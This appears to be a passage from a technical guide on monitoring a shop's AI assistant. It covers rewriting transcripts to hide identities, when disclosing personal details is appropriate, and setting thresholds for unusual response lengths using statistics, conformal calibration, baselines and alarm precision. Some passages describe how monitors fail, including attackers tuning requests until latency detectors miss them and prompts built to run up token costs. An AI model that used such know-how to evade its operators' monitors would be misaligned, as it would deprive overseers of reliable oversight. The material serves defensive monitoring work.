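| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide eight personal attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own system | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The identification ranges cover the three attacking models, and AURA's also cover three versions of the system. "Useful information" means links between a person's background and what they said, which is what a researcher would want from an interview.

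AURA does well partly because a model with web search first looks in each interview for details that could identify the person, instead of working from a fixed list. The software then rewrites the text until a model can no longer infer those details, and compares the result with the original to find the passages that changed. It writes several new versions of only those passages and picks the one that reveals the least. When AURA used only the eight fixed attributes, such as age and occupation, the attackers identified between 3 and 14 people.

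The sample is small, and Li and colleagues warn that AURA gives no formal guarantee against future models. Still, the gap between AURA and Presidio is large with all three attackers.

Presidio's result is also better than it might seem, because the attackers failed to identify between 13 and 27 of the 53 people after it ran, and it kept nearly all the useful information. Redaction has other benefits that this test doesn't measure. A thief can use a card number without knowing anything else about its owner, so removing it is worthwhile even if the rest of the message identifies the owner.

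A middle course is to keep redacting but choose the passages differently. Wen and Li trained a small model to find the phrases that agents had relied on to identify people. Deleting these phrases removed 2.64% of the characters and lowered average accuracy to 35.1%, compared with 62.0% for Presidio. Replacing details with false ones worked about as well, at 34.2%, although some models noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. False details would be a bad choice for the shop, because the assistant might answer a complaint that the customer never made.

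A rewrite of the head teacher's message could be as short as "The customer was away when the kettle arrived." This is enough for most replies, but if the shop gives extra time to customers affected by storms, the assistant needs to know about the storm. The shop can't always predict which details will matter, and rewriting every message adds a model call each time. It makes more sense to redact live chats and save rewriting for transcripts the shop plans to publish or share, since strangers could search those for years.

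### One phone number, several recipients

Even if a filter could work out everything a text reveals, that would not be enough to determine whether revealing it is wrong. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, a disclosure is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms or purpose for which it is shared. Brynjólfsson and colleagues, who based RedactionBench on this theory, give the example of a phone number, which is harmless in a public directory but sensitive in a medical record.

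Suppose the shop's assistant sends Priya's number, 07700 900123, in four messages:

| Recipient | Purpose | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | To confirm that the shop has the right number | Yes |
| The courier | To arrange the delivery | Yes |
| The courier | To ask her on a date | No |
| Another customer | None, because a fault mixed up two conversations | No |

As with the delivery address, the text is the same each time, so the filter gets two of the four messages wrong whether it masks the number or lets it through. A more accurate recogniser would still find the number in all four, so it would not help.

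Checking who is logged in would distinguish Priya from the other customer, but it would not help with the two courier cases, where the recipient is the same and only the purpose differs. The shop could handle those outside the filter, for instance by giving the courier a forwarding number that stops working after the delivery.

A written policy can supply some of the missing context. One of the policies in RedacBench forbids disclosing instructors' names publicly without consent. A model can judge whether a disclosure is public if the software specifies where the text is going, but an instructor's consent is usually recorded elsewhere. Missing context may also help explain why the 85 people in RedactionBench's user study disagreed so often about contextual items. A single line can change whether text is sensitive. Brynjólfsson and colleagues note that the figures in a quarterly financial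 report can be harmless until a heading marks the document as an internal memo not for distribution.

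## What an unusual output length can reveal

A length monitor only counts tokens, without working out what the text means or who will read it, so running it on every response takes little compute. But the count is hard to interpret without knowing why responses stop where they do.

### How a response ends

A response ends when the software picks the end-of-sequence token or when the response reaches a limit. The limit can be the operator's maximum, say 8,000 tokens for the shop, or the end of the context window, the total amount of text the model can process at once. The software picks each token at random according to probabilities that the model calculates, so the length of a response depends partly on chance.

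The programming interface usually reports why a response stopped. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* says that every successful response from a Claude model includes a stop reason. One value means that the model refused. Another means that the response filled the context window, and Anthropic tells developers to treat that response as truncated.

A response can end naturally and still be unusable. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* warns that Claude sometimes returns an empty response of two or three tokens that is still marked as having finished naturally.

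### Faults that change the length

Several faults make responses longer or shorter than usual, but the length alone seldom identifies the fault:

| Fault | Effect on length | Does length identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | Usually runs to the limit | No, because a long list can too |
| Missing end token | Usually runs to the limit | No, for the same reason |
| Truncation | Stops at a limit | Nearly, but the stop reason is more reliable |
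| Empty reply | A few tokens at most | Yes, but not why it is empty |
| Sudden refusal | Often short | No, because many good answers are short |
| Bulk copying of records | Long if there are many records | No |
| Changed prompt or model version | Shifts the typical length | No |

In a repetition loop, each copy of a phrase makes another copy more likely, so the model rarely stops repeating it. Output can also run long because of a missing end token. If a developer formats the conversation differently from the model's training data, the model may answer the user's question properly, then invent the user's next message and answer that too.

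Truncated responses can be short. If a conversation has nearly filled the context window, the next answer could break off after 50 tokens. Refusals can also come at any point. Anthropic's *handle streaming refusals* describes responses that end in a refusal partway through, and the operator still pays for the tokens generated before the refusal.

Copied data makes an output unusually long only when there is a lot of it. Suppose a fault in the shop's search gives the model a page of other customers' records, each about 50 tokens long. Copying 100 of them into an answer adds 5,000 tokens, which a length monitor could easily flag. A single copied record is still a leak, but it adds only 50 tokens, which is well within ordinary variation.

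A changed prompt or model can affect every response without making any of them look strange. If the median response length falls from 200 tokens to 120 after an update, a 120-token answer still looks normal by itself. Engineers can detect the change only by comparing many responses from before and after the update.

### How much normal lengths vary

Normal responses to the same prompt can vary widely in length. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) took 1,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and generated 100 responses to each. On average, the 90th percentile of response length was 4.62 times the prompt's median, and the 99th percentile was 10.77 times.

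If the median answer to a question is 200 tokens, these ratios give a 90th percentile of 924 tokens and a 99th of 2,154. About one answer in a hundred would therefore be longer than 2,000 tokens even if nothing was wrong. The longest tenth of the responses in the study accounted for 35.7% of the total length.

A simple model of how responses end would predict much less variation. Suppose the chance of picking the end token is the same at every step, and call it p. The chance that a response is longer than n tokens is then:

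(1 − p)ⁿ

If a response had the same chance, p, of ending at each token, a median length of 200 tokens would put p at about 0.35%. The share of responses still going would halve every 200 tokens, so the 99th percentile would be only 6.6 times the median. About one response in 1,000 would pass 2,000 tokens, and one in a million would pass 4,000.

In reality, the chance of ending depends on what the model has started to write. Once it opens a bracket in a piece of structured data, for example, it is very unlikely to stop before closing it. Some responses therefore have a much lower chance of ending than others. The researchers assume that, for small values of p, the density of responses with that chance of ending is about c × p^(α−1), where c and α are positive constants. Averaging the formula above over all the responses then gives, for large n:

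share longer than n tokens ≈ c × Γ(α) / n^α

Here Γ(α) depends only on α. If α is 2, doubling the length divides the share by four, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens or from 10,000 to 20,000. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because values many times the median are far more common than under a bell curve.

The measured lengths support this. The researchers fitted several standard curves to the 100 lengths for each prompt. An exponential curve, which corresponds to a constant chance of ending, passed a statistical test of fit for only 10.7% of prompts. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve, passed for 60.3%. The log-t, a similar curve with a heavier tail, did best at 93.1%. The exponential curve clearly fits badly, even though these pass rates are probably too generous because the researchers tested each curve on the same lengths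 they had fitted it to. The log-t also benefits from an extra adjustable setting.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, also conclude that a prompt has a distribution of response lengths rather than one true length. They generated 16 responses per prompt with two small models, on maths, coding, long-text and chat tasks. Responses typically differed from their prompt's median length by 11.5% to 18.2%, depending on the model and task. In six examples, the longest response was between 2 and 4 times the median, but none came from chat.

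Software can predict some of the variation in output length between prompts. Wang and colleagues trained a predictor that estimated the median output length for chat prompts with an average error of 114 tokens for one model and 93 for the other. A monitor with such a predictor could allow for a longer answer when a customer asks for the full warranty terms. It still couldn't predict which of several answers to the same question would be unusually long.

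### When a long answer is what the user asked for

Many very long responses come from models following instructions. Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026), who work for the security vendor DeepKeep, measured this in *BenchOverflow* with nine kinds of plain request, such as requests for 1,200 trivia questions, the full text of an old pamphlet or a poem that never ends. They sent 100 requests of each kind to nine models, repeating each request four times per model, with a limit of 5,000 tokens per response. For comparison, they did the same with 100 ordinary prompts from OASST2, a public collection of conversations with assistants. The full test produced 36,000 responses.

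Feiglin and colleagues report "cap-saturation rates", the shares of responses that pass 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. Most kinds of request often pushed responses past 1,000 tokens. The two kinds that dominated at 5,000 were requests that named a huge quantity and requests for text that uses up tokens quickly, such as the numbers from 1 to 10,000 written out in words.

Feiglin and colleagues say that responses to ordinary prompts rarely passed any of the three marks, but this can't be true of every model. GPT-5's responses to those prompts averaged 1,933 tokens. Responses were limited to 5,000 tokens, so at least 23% of GPT-5's must have been longer than 1,000. Its count probably includes hidden reasoning, because the researchers used the provider's token counts.

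The researchers also tried adding a one-sentence reminder to be concise. These are the results for five of the nine models on the ordinary prompts, with another model judging whether each response fully answered the request:

| Model | Mean tokens, without → with reminder | Fully answered, without → with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 → 1,365 | 93.2% → 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 → 112 | 90.2% → 76.8% |
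| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 → 51 | 93.2% → 54.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,301 → 152 | 85.8% → 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 950 → 70 | 78.2% → 32.8% |

The reminder also shortened responses to most of the excessive requests, but it had less effect on the ones that use up tokens quickly. On ordinary prompts, it mostly turned full answers into partial ones, which is a serious drawback for every model in the table except GPT-5.

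These figures also show how easily a baseline goes out of date. The longest average was more than six times the shortest, so replacing one model with another could change the shop's typical response length severalfold even if nothing was wrong. Adding one sentence to the prompt could cut that length by 92%. If the shop added such a reminder to save money, the length monitor would show that responses had become shorter, but it wouldn't show that many had also become less useful.

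Refusals varied in length as well. Some models apologised that a request would take too long, promised a short version, and then wrote several thousand tokens. The judge also counted partial answers as refusals, which probably explains some of the long ones. A monitor that flagged only short responses would miss these long refusals.

### Adding repetition to length

A monitor can distinguish loops from long answers the user wanted by checking whether the response repeats itself. Exact repetition is easy to find, but some loops change a detail each time. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that explained how to create a database table again and again, changing only the table's name.

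Yu and colleagues built a detector that uses the model's internal activity rather than its text. It starts once a response reaches 400 tokens, which is longer than 78% of the responses in ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. For each token, it records which of the model's internal units, or "neurons", are active. For every pair of tokens, it then calculates the share of neurons that are in the same state, active or inactive, for both.

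For each token, the detector keeps only its highest similarity to any other token. This value averaged around 0.85 in normal text but rose above 0.95 in loops, because the model was repeating nearly the same internal states. A small neural network takes these values, both in their original order and sorted, and estimates whether the response is in a loop. If so, the software stops the response.

The network takes 0.36 milliseconds per check, compared with the 14 to 25 milliseconds that GPT-4o typically took to write a token, so the network can run after every token. Across six open models, it had an average accuracy of 95.24%, an F1 score of 0.87 and a false-positive rate of 2.59%. Recall averaged 0.83 but varied widely between models. The detector caught every loop in one version of Vicuna but only half of those in the larger version of Llama 2.

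The test loops came from prompts made of random tokens. Loops that start during an ordinary conversation may look different inside the model, so the detector could do better or worse on them. The detector also needs the model's internal states, which companies that sell access to their models generally don't provide. A shop that uses such a model would have to look for repeated phrases in the text, and allow for legitimate repetition, such as a list of ten orders with the same delivery address.

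Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, combine length and repetition in a different way. They point out that heavy use of computing power doesn't prove an attack, because legitimate long requests need it too. Their system gives each user a score, which falls when the user's requests look unusually demanding, and uses it to set a soft limit on length:

soft limit = minimum + (current score / starting score) × (maximum − minimum)

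The minimum soft limit is twice the average response length. If the shop's average were 300 tokens and its maximum 8,000, a user with half the starting score would have a soft limit of 600 + 0.5 × 7,400 = 4,300 tokens. Past that point, the software makes the end token more likely, and more likely still as the response repeats itself. The response can then finish instead of being cut off mid-word. This method requires control over how the software picks tokens.

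### Hard limits and alarms

Some people make models write at length on purpose, to slow a service down for others or to run up its operator's bill. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes this under "unbounded consumption" in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The term covers applications that let users run a model excessively and without control, which can lead to denial of service, financial loss and theft of the model by copying its behaviour. Unbounded consumption can also come from a flood of short requests, which can be just as expensive.

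A hard token limit caps the computation needed to write each response, whatever makes the response long, because each output token takes one step of computation. It doesn't cap the computation needed to read the request. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the shop's 100,000 daily responses can't exceed 800 million tokens, even if a fault prevents the model from ever generating its end token.

In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue for enforcing such budgets "by construction". A detector has to classify each request as malicious or not, and attackers can keep adjusting their requests until it gets one wrong. A budget applies without classifying requests, so attackers have no classifier to fool. In one attack that the survey covers, malicious requests got past three detectors between 98.4% and 99.8% of the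 time. Gu and colleagues caution that this is evidence against those detectors, not against every future one.

A conciseness reminder like the one in *BenchOverflow*, or training a model to write less, may shorten the average response, but the model can still produce a long one. Only software that counts tokens and stops the response at a set limit guarantees a maximum length.

The limit that provides this guarantee also cuts off legitimate users who need a long answer. If the shop lowered its limit to 2,000 tokens, the worst-case total would fall to 200 million tokens a day. But if its responses varied in length as much as those to the average prompt in the study of 1,000 prompts, slightly more than 1% of them would be cut off. That would affect over 1,000 customers a day, many of whom probably asked complicated questions. An attacker can also keep every response under the limit and send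 more requests, so the shop needs a quota for each customer.

An anomaly alarm doesn't interfere with responses, so it can be much more sensitive than a limit. It can flag a 6,000-token response that an 8,000-token limit allows, so an engineer can check whether the model was looping or copying records. It can also detect empty replies or a falling median length, which a maximum can't prevent. However, an alarm doesn't stop the model, so if a loop starts at night, the bill grows until somebody intervenes.

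It therefore makes sense to use both a limit and an alarm, with the limit high enough that few genuine answers reach it and the alarm well below it. The shop should also count how often responses hit the limit. A sudden rise in that count after an update is a much stronger sign of a fault than a single long response.

### Counting hidden reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the visible answer may be a small part of what it wrote. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that developers who use its API can't see the reasoning tokens, but that these tokens take up space in the context window and OpenAI charges for them. *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the example of a 300-token answer after 3,000 tokens of reasoning. The customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens, eleven times the visible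 length.

A monitor that counts only visible tokens would miss most of this cost. Gu and colleagues cite a report of a harmless-looking prompt that set off tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. But the total alone can't distinguish a long answer from a short answer to a hard question, so the shop would do better to record visible and hidden tokens separately and keep a baseline for each.

Separate counts of reasoning and answer tokens also help explain empty replies. If the maximum covers both, the model can use all 8,000 tokens on reasoning and leave none for the answer. The customer gets a blank reply, just as she would from a model that stopped after two tokens, but the shop pays for 8,000. Trying again may fix the two-token reply, while the 8,000-token one needs a higher limit or a setting that makes the model reason less.

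## How a length threshold is set

Engineers need some model of normal lengths to choose a length threshold. Suppose the natural logarithms of the shop's response lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the median response is still 200 tokens. One standard deviation up or down multiplies or divides the length by about 2.7, so roughly two-thirds of responses have between 74 and 544 tokens. Real lengths only roughly fit this distribution, called the log-normal, but it is simple enough for comparing different rules.

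### Raw lengths and logarithms

The most familiar rule uses the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and the mean:

z = (length − mean) / standard deviation

Engineers often flag anything with a z-score above 3 or below −3. On a bell curve, 0.27% of values fall outside those limits, half on each side. But the raw lengths in the example are lopsided. A few very long responses pull the mean up to 330 tokens and the standard deviation up to 432, so the upper limit is 330 + 3 × 432 = 1,626 tokens. About 1.8% of normal responses are longer than that, which means 1,800 false alarms a day. The lower limit is −966 tokens, so the rule can never flag a response for being too short, even if it is empty.

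Taking logarithms first fixes both problems. The limits are then 200 divided by e³ and 200 multiplied by e³, or about 10 and 4,017 tokens. The upper limit flags about 135 normal responses a day, and the lower one catches a reply of two or three tokens. (Zero has no logarithm, so the software has to count completely empty replies separately.)

Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, show the same problem in blood lead levels from 33 children whose fathers worked at a battery factory. A standard rule flagged the highest reading on the raw scale but flagged none on a logarithmic scale. They also warn that somebody could pick a transformation that hides real outliers, so the choice should have a reason beyond getting fewer alarms.

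The figure of 135 depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the shop's lengths followed the heavier-tailed log-t curve from *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, with the same middle half as the example, roughly 1,700 normal responses a day would exceed 4,017 tokens. Neither figure is a forecast, because the study fitted a separate curve to each prompt and the shop's traffic mixes many prompts. Before switching on any rule, the shop should run it on recorded traffic and count the alarms.

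### Rules that extreme values barely affect

Outliers also inflate the mean and standard deviation, which makes them harder to detect. Iglewicz and Hoaglin demonstrate this with ten numbers, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and the other two 8.2 and 8.3. The two large values have z-scores of only 1.87 and 1.91. No z-score in a sample of n values can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.85 for ten values, so a cut-off of 3 could never flag anything in a sample that small.

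Their alternative replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). To get the MAD, the software measures how far each value is from the median, then takes the median of those distances. The modified z-score is:

M = 0.6745 × (length − median) / MAD

The constant makes M comparable to an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest flagging values of M above 3.5 or below -3.5. Among their ten numbers, the two large ones have M values of 25.86 and 26.31.

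Another option is to use the quartiles, Q1 and Q3, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. The rule flags anything outside two "fences":

Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) and Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

Neither rule makes up for leaving out the logarithms. On raw lengths, both do worse than the ordinary z-score, because they ignore the long tail when they measure the spread and then flag much of it:

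| Rule | Upper limit, raw lengths | False alarms a day | Upper limit, logarithms | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 1,626 | 1,800 | 4,017 | 135 |
| Median and MAD | 822 | 7,900 | 6,623 | 23 |
| Interquartile fences | 829 | 7,800 | 2,970 | 350 |

The MAD also fails if more than half of the responses have the same length, for instance because the assistant often sends a stock reply. The MAD is then zero, and any other length gets an infinite score.

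Fences are better for a quick look at the data than for automatic blocking. Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that in samples of 100 values from a perfect bell curve, the rule flagged at least one value 52.3% of the time. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 3 cuts this to 0.3%. In the shop's case, a multiplier of 3 would put the upper fence on the logarithmic scale at about 22,500 tokens, so the rule would never flag a response as too long, because no response can exceed 8,000.

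Small differences between formulas matter too. PromptGate, a small vendor, sets its limit for total tokens and other measures at the median plus 3.5 times the MAD, according to its *Anomaly Alerts* documentation. This looks like Iglewicz and Hoaglin's rule but leaves out their factor of 0.6745. With that factor, the limit would be the median plus 5.19 times the MAD. On a bell curve, PromptGate's limit is about 2.4 standard deviations above the median. Because PromptGate checks each endpoint every five minutes, that limit would produce two or three false alarms a day for each measure, per endpoint.

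### Using the longest responses themselves

The shop could avoid assuming a curve by using an empirical quantile. It would sort a day's 100,000 response lengths and set the threshold at the 135th longest, so that about 0.135% of similar traffic would exceed it. However, few responses determine the threshold. With only 1,000 responses, one or two would lie beyond it, and its position would be mostly luck. If more than 0.135% of responses hit the 8,000-token limit, the threshold would equal that limit and no response could exceed it.

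Extreme-value methods use more of the tail. The shop first picks a fairly high length, u, and fits a curve to the amount by which longer responses exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses far enough out approximately follow a generalised Pareto curve:

share longer than x = s × (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here, s is the share of responses longer than u, β sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. The shop solves the formula for x to find the threshold.

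In the example, 5% of responses are longer than 1,036 tokens. A β of 500 and a ξ of 0.28 match the curve's shape at that point. For a false-positive rate of 0.135%, the formula gives a threshold of about 4,160 tokens, close to the exact 4,017. This method uses the 5,000 responses a day that are longer than 1,036 tokens, instead of only the 135 that are longer than the exact threshold.

The threshold is very sensitive to ξ, which is hard to estimate. The power-law tail in the previous section corresponds to a ξ of 1/α, or 0.5 if α is 2. With the other numbers unchanged, this raises the threshold to about 6,100 tokens. The token limit makes ξ even harder to estimate, because a response cut off at 8,000 tokens could have gone on to 9,000 or 90,000. The fit has to treat these censored values as "at least 8,000", or it will underestimate how heavy the tail is.

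### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to set a threshold with a guaranteed false-positive rate and no assumption about the curve. Suppose the shop collects 9,999 responses that people have confirmed as normal, and sets the threshold at the tenth longest. A new normal response is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 places in the combined ranking. It passes the threshold only if it is among the ten longest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. In general, for n calibration responses and a target rate a, the threshold is the value in this position, counting from the shortest:

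(n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up

At least 999 normal responses are necessary for a target of 0.1%. With fewer, the position is beyond the end of the list.

The guarantee requires the new response and the calibration responses to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. An update to the model breaks this assumption. A holiday rush could also break it if customers start asking different questions.

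The 0.1% is also an average over all the calibration samples the shop might have drawn. In nearly half of those samples, the true rate would be above 0.1%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) contrasts this "control in expectation" with control at high probability, which needs a more cautious threshold and typically a larger sample. The shop could be at least 95% sure of staying under 0.1% by using the fifth-longest response instead of the tenth-longest. On the example's curve, this raises the threshold from about 4,400 tokens to about 5,400.

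How the software computes the safety margin makes a huge difference for rare events. The standard bound in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) adds this to the measured error rate:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With a δ of 5% and a target of 0.1%, the shop would need about 1.8 million normal responses to use this bound, even if none of them set off the alarm. It would need so many because the bound works for any error score between 0 and 1 and the target is so low.

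A guaranteed false-positive rate says nothing about recall. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes CRC Monitor, by Mona Schirmer, Metod Jazbec and colleagues, which uses this kind of calibration on safety scores instead of lengths. With a false-positive limit of 20%, it caught about 80% of the wrong maths solutions written by one small model and almost 99.5% of the harmful outputs in one dataset. In another collection of harmful conversations, it caught only 32%. (A limit of 20% would also allow 20,000 false alarms a day at the shop.)

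### Separate baselines

A single threshold suits few of the shop's responses. Suppose answers about parcel tracking have a median of 60 tokens and answers about warranties a median of 800, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The three-standard-deviation limits are then 269 tokens for tracking and 3,585 for warranties. A tracking answer of 1,500 tokens is very unusual, but the shop-wide limit of 4,017 would let it through.

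Languages need separate baselines too, because models split text in some languages into more tokens than in others. If replies in one language were 1.5 times as long as average, with the same spread, about 0.47% of normal ones would exceed the 4,017-token threshold, giving customers who write in that language three and a half times as many false alarms. The model version also matters, because average lengths can differ sixfold between models, as shown in the previous section.

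Each split leaves less data for each baseline. Five tasks, six languages and two model versions make 60 groups, with an average of about 1,700 responses a day and far fewer in the smallest. If a group's lengths follow the example's curve, the estimated limit will usually fall within these ranges:

| Responses in the group | Limit estimated from logarithms (true value 4,017) | Normal responses beyond the true limit |
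|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,540–6,360 | 0.135 on average |
| 1,000 | 3,470–4,650 | 1.35 on average |
| 10,000 | 3,840–4,210 | 13.5 on average |

A thousand responses are enough to calculate a usable limit from the logarithms of their lengths, but an empirical quantile this extreme needs tens of thousands. For small groups, it makes sense to estimate each group's median separately and use the spread from similar groups.

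Software can also predict a baseline from each prompt instead of sorting requests into groups. Wang and colleagues had the model answer each training prompt 16 times and trained their predictor on the results. On chat prompts, the predictor's average error was less than half that of using the same guess for every prompt, but still around 100 tokens, which is large next to a 60-token tracking answer. Training on 10,000 prompts this way would take 160,000 responses, more than the shop sends in a day.

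Their predictor also needs the model's internal state after it processes the prompt, which a shop using a hosted model usually can't get. *Scheduling LLM Inference* avoids this by using a small separate model that processes the prompt's text. It predicts both the typical response length and the spread, and accounted for 82% and 76% of their variation between prompts, respectively. The spread is useful because a response at three times the predicted length is much more unusual for a prompt whose responses are similar in length than for one whose responses vary widely. A new version of the shop's model could make either predictor out of date.

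### Faults in the baseline

So far, every baseline has contained only normal responses. Suppose instead that the shop collects its baseline during a bad week, when 2% of responses run to the 8,000-token limit. This is what happens to five rules:

| Rule | Limit from clean data | Limit from faulty data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation, raw lengths | 1,626 | 3,951 |
| Mean and standard deviation, logarithms | 4,017 | 6,135 |
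| Median and MAD, logarithms | 6,623 | 7,386 |
| Interquartile fences, logarithms | 2,970 | 3,278 |
| Empirical quantile, top 0.135% | 4,017 | 8,000 |

The quantile is distorted most, because the faulty responses fill the whole part of the list that determines it. The median and quartiles depend on the middle of the data, so the rules that use them hardly change. The MAD still has some meaning when almost half the data is faulty.

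Deleting the longest responses from the baseline sets the limit too low, because some of them are legitimate. Repeating the process lowers it further each time. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend recording every outlier and its cause, if known, and excluding only clear errors. They note that an outlier is often a sign of a larger fault, so finding the cause can be more useful than fixing the single case.

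Monitoring services update their baselines automatically, so a fault can become part of the baseline. CloudWatch, the monitoring service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), builds its baseline from up to two weeks of data and keeps adjusting it, according to *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*. Operators can exclude periods such as software releases from that data. AWS's troubleshooting advice notes that the expected range will include a spike from the previous 14 days unless operators exclude it.

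An intentional change causes the opposite problem. After the shop switches to a model that writes longer answers, every alarm is false until the baseline catches up. *Anomaly Monitor*, from Datadog, another monitoring company, offers a choice between these errors. Its "agile" method adapts quickly to a new level, but in one example it treats an hour-long fault as normal and then flags the recovery. Its "robust" method keeps the old baseline through a long fault, but takes longer to adjust to an intended change.

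Datadog's seasonal methods also need at least three full cycles of data, so a weekly pattern takes at least three weeks to learn. A team that changes its model or prompt every two weeks would never have three weeks of data from the same model and prompt.

Any regularly updated baseline can miss a slow drift in length. If responses grow by 1% a week, they are only about 2% longer than two weeks earlier, but after a year they are 68% longer. Also comparing them with a fixed sample from the last approved release would reveal this growth.

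### How many alarms are real

Suppose ten of the shop's 100,000 daily responses are runaways, such as repetition loops, and the limit of 4,017 tokens catches nine. It also flags 135 normal responses, so precision is:

9 / (9 + 135) = 6.25%

About 15 of every 16 alarms are false, even though recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is only 0.135%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about software that searches computer records for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose computers produce 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. If the software catches both but also raises 100 false alarms, its precision is about 2%. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, it could flag only one harmless event in 100,000. At that false-positive rate, raising recall from 70% to 100% increases precision only from 58% to 66%.

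Axelsson worried that operators would learn to ignore such alarms. From research on people who run power stations and factories, he inferred that most would stop trusting a device if half of its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection at the time, so the exact level is uncertain, but if only 6% of alarms were real, the shop's engineers would probably stop checking them.

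Raising the threshold can't solve this in the example. For half the alarms to be real, the shop could have no more than nine false alarms a day, which would require a threshold of about 8,500 tokens, above the hard limit. Even a threshold of 8,000 tokens would flag 11 normal responses a day.

A second check on the flagged responses works better. If the repetition detector in the previous section did as well on these 144 responses as in its own tests, it would correctly identify seven or eight runaways and mistake three or four normal responses for runaways, so precision would be about 68%. The real figure may be lower because long, legitimate answers often contain repetitive lists. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes the same arrangement for safety scores, where a lightweight signal runs all the time and a more resource-intensive check runs only when that signal looks bad.

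### Weighing misses against reviews

The right threshold depends on what a miss costs. Suppose a review costs £1 of an engineer's time, and the ten daily runaways vary in length. All ten exceed 2,000 tokens, nine exceed 4,017, eight exceed 6,000 and seven reach the limit of 8,000. The daily cost is then the number of reviews plus the cost of each runaway that the alarm misses:

| Alarm threshold | Runaways caught | False alarms | Daily cost if a miss costs £20 | If a miss costs £200 | If a miss costs £2,000 |
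|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 1,065 | £1,075 | £1,075 | **£1,075** |
| 4,017 | 9 | 135 | £164 | **£344** | £2,144 |
| 6,000 | 8 | 34 | £82 | £442 | £4,042 |
| 8,000 | 7 | 11 | **£78** | £618 | £6,018 |

The threshold that best balances reviews against missed runaways in each case is in bold. Lowering the threshold from 4,017 tokens to 2,000 adds 931 reviews and catches one more runaway, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than 931 extra reviews. By the same reasoning, if a miss is as bad as N reviews, a single response is worth reviewing when the chance that it is a runaway exceeds 1/N.

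Failing to flag an ordinary loop costs little. If output costs £10 per million tokens, an 8,000-token response costs 8p, far less than having it reviewed. A low threshold makes sense only if a long response might mean something worse, such as a page of other customers' records or a fault that will affect thousands more responses.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when most are false, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time" policies for deciding how to respond. The shop could apply a similar idea by waiting for a cluster of alarms before responding. With 135 false alarms a day, it can expect five or six an hour, so an hour with 20 is a good reason to call an engineer.

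### Small changes to every response

If an update makes every response 10% longer, no single reply looks unusual, but the average of many replies varies far less than one reply does. On the logarithmic scale, a 10% rise is a shift of 0.095, and the standard error of the average, its typical random error, is 1/√n for n responses. The shift therefore equals three standard errors when n is about 1,000:

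0.095 / (1/√1,000) ≈ 3

The shop sends that many responses in less than 15 minutes. With raw lengths, it would need about 1,550 responses, because a few very long ones make the average vary widely. Counting alarms is much slower, because the rise brings the number of normal responses over 4,017 tokens from 135 to about 184 a day, a change that would take most of a day to stand out from ordinary variation.

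Monitoring services mostly work with averages or other summaries too. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics*, Amazon's service for running language models reports output token counts to CloudWatch separately for each model. In its instructions for setting up alarms, AWS gives a default range of two standard deviations. The sample code, written for network traffic, averages the data over five minutes and sounds the alarm after two periods in a row outside the range. (A note under the code gives the width as three standard deviations, but the code itself uses two.)

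If the shop used these settings for output length, each period would contain about 347 responses, and the average length would vary by about 23 tokens from one period to the next. A single runaway response of 8,000 tokens would raise the average by only 22 tokens, so the alarm would almost never catch it. If every response became 10% longer, the average would rise by 33 tokens and the alarm would take around 80 minutes to trigger, assuming the expected range didn't adapt in the meantime.

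A moving average updates continuously instead of in blocks. The simplest takes the last 1,000 responses, adding the newest and dropping the oldest each time. An exponentially weighted version needs only one stored number:

new average = w × latest value + (1 − w) × old average

With a weight w of 0.002, this average is about as steady as a simple average of 1,000 responses, and each response's influence halves after about 350 more. A larger w makes the average react faster to a big change but also makes it noisier, so small changes are harder to detect.

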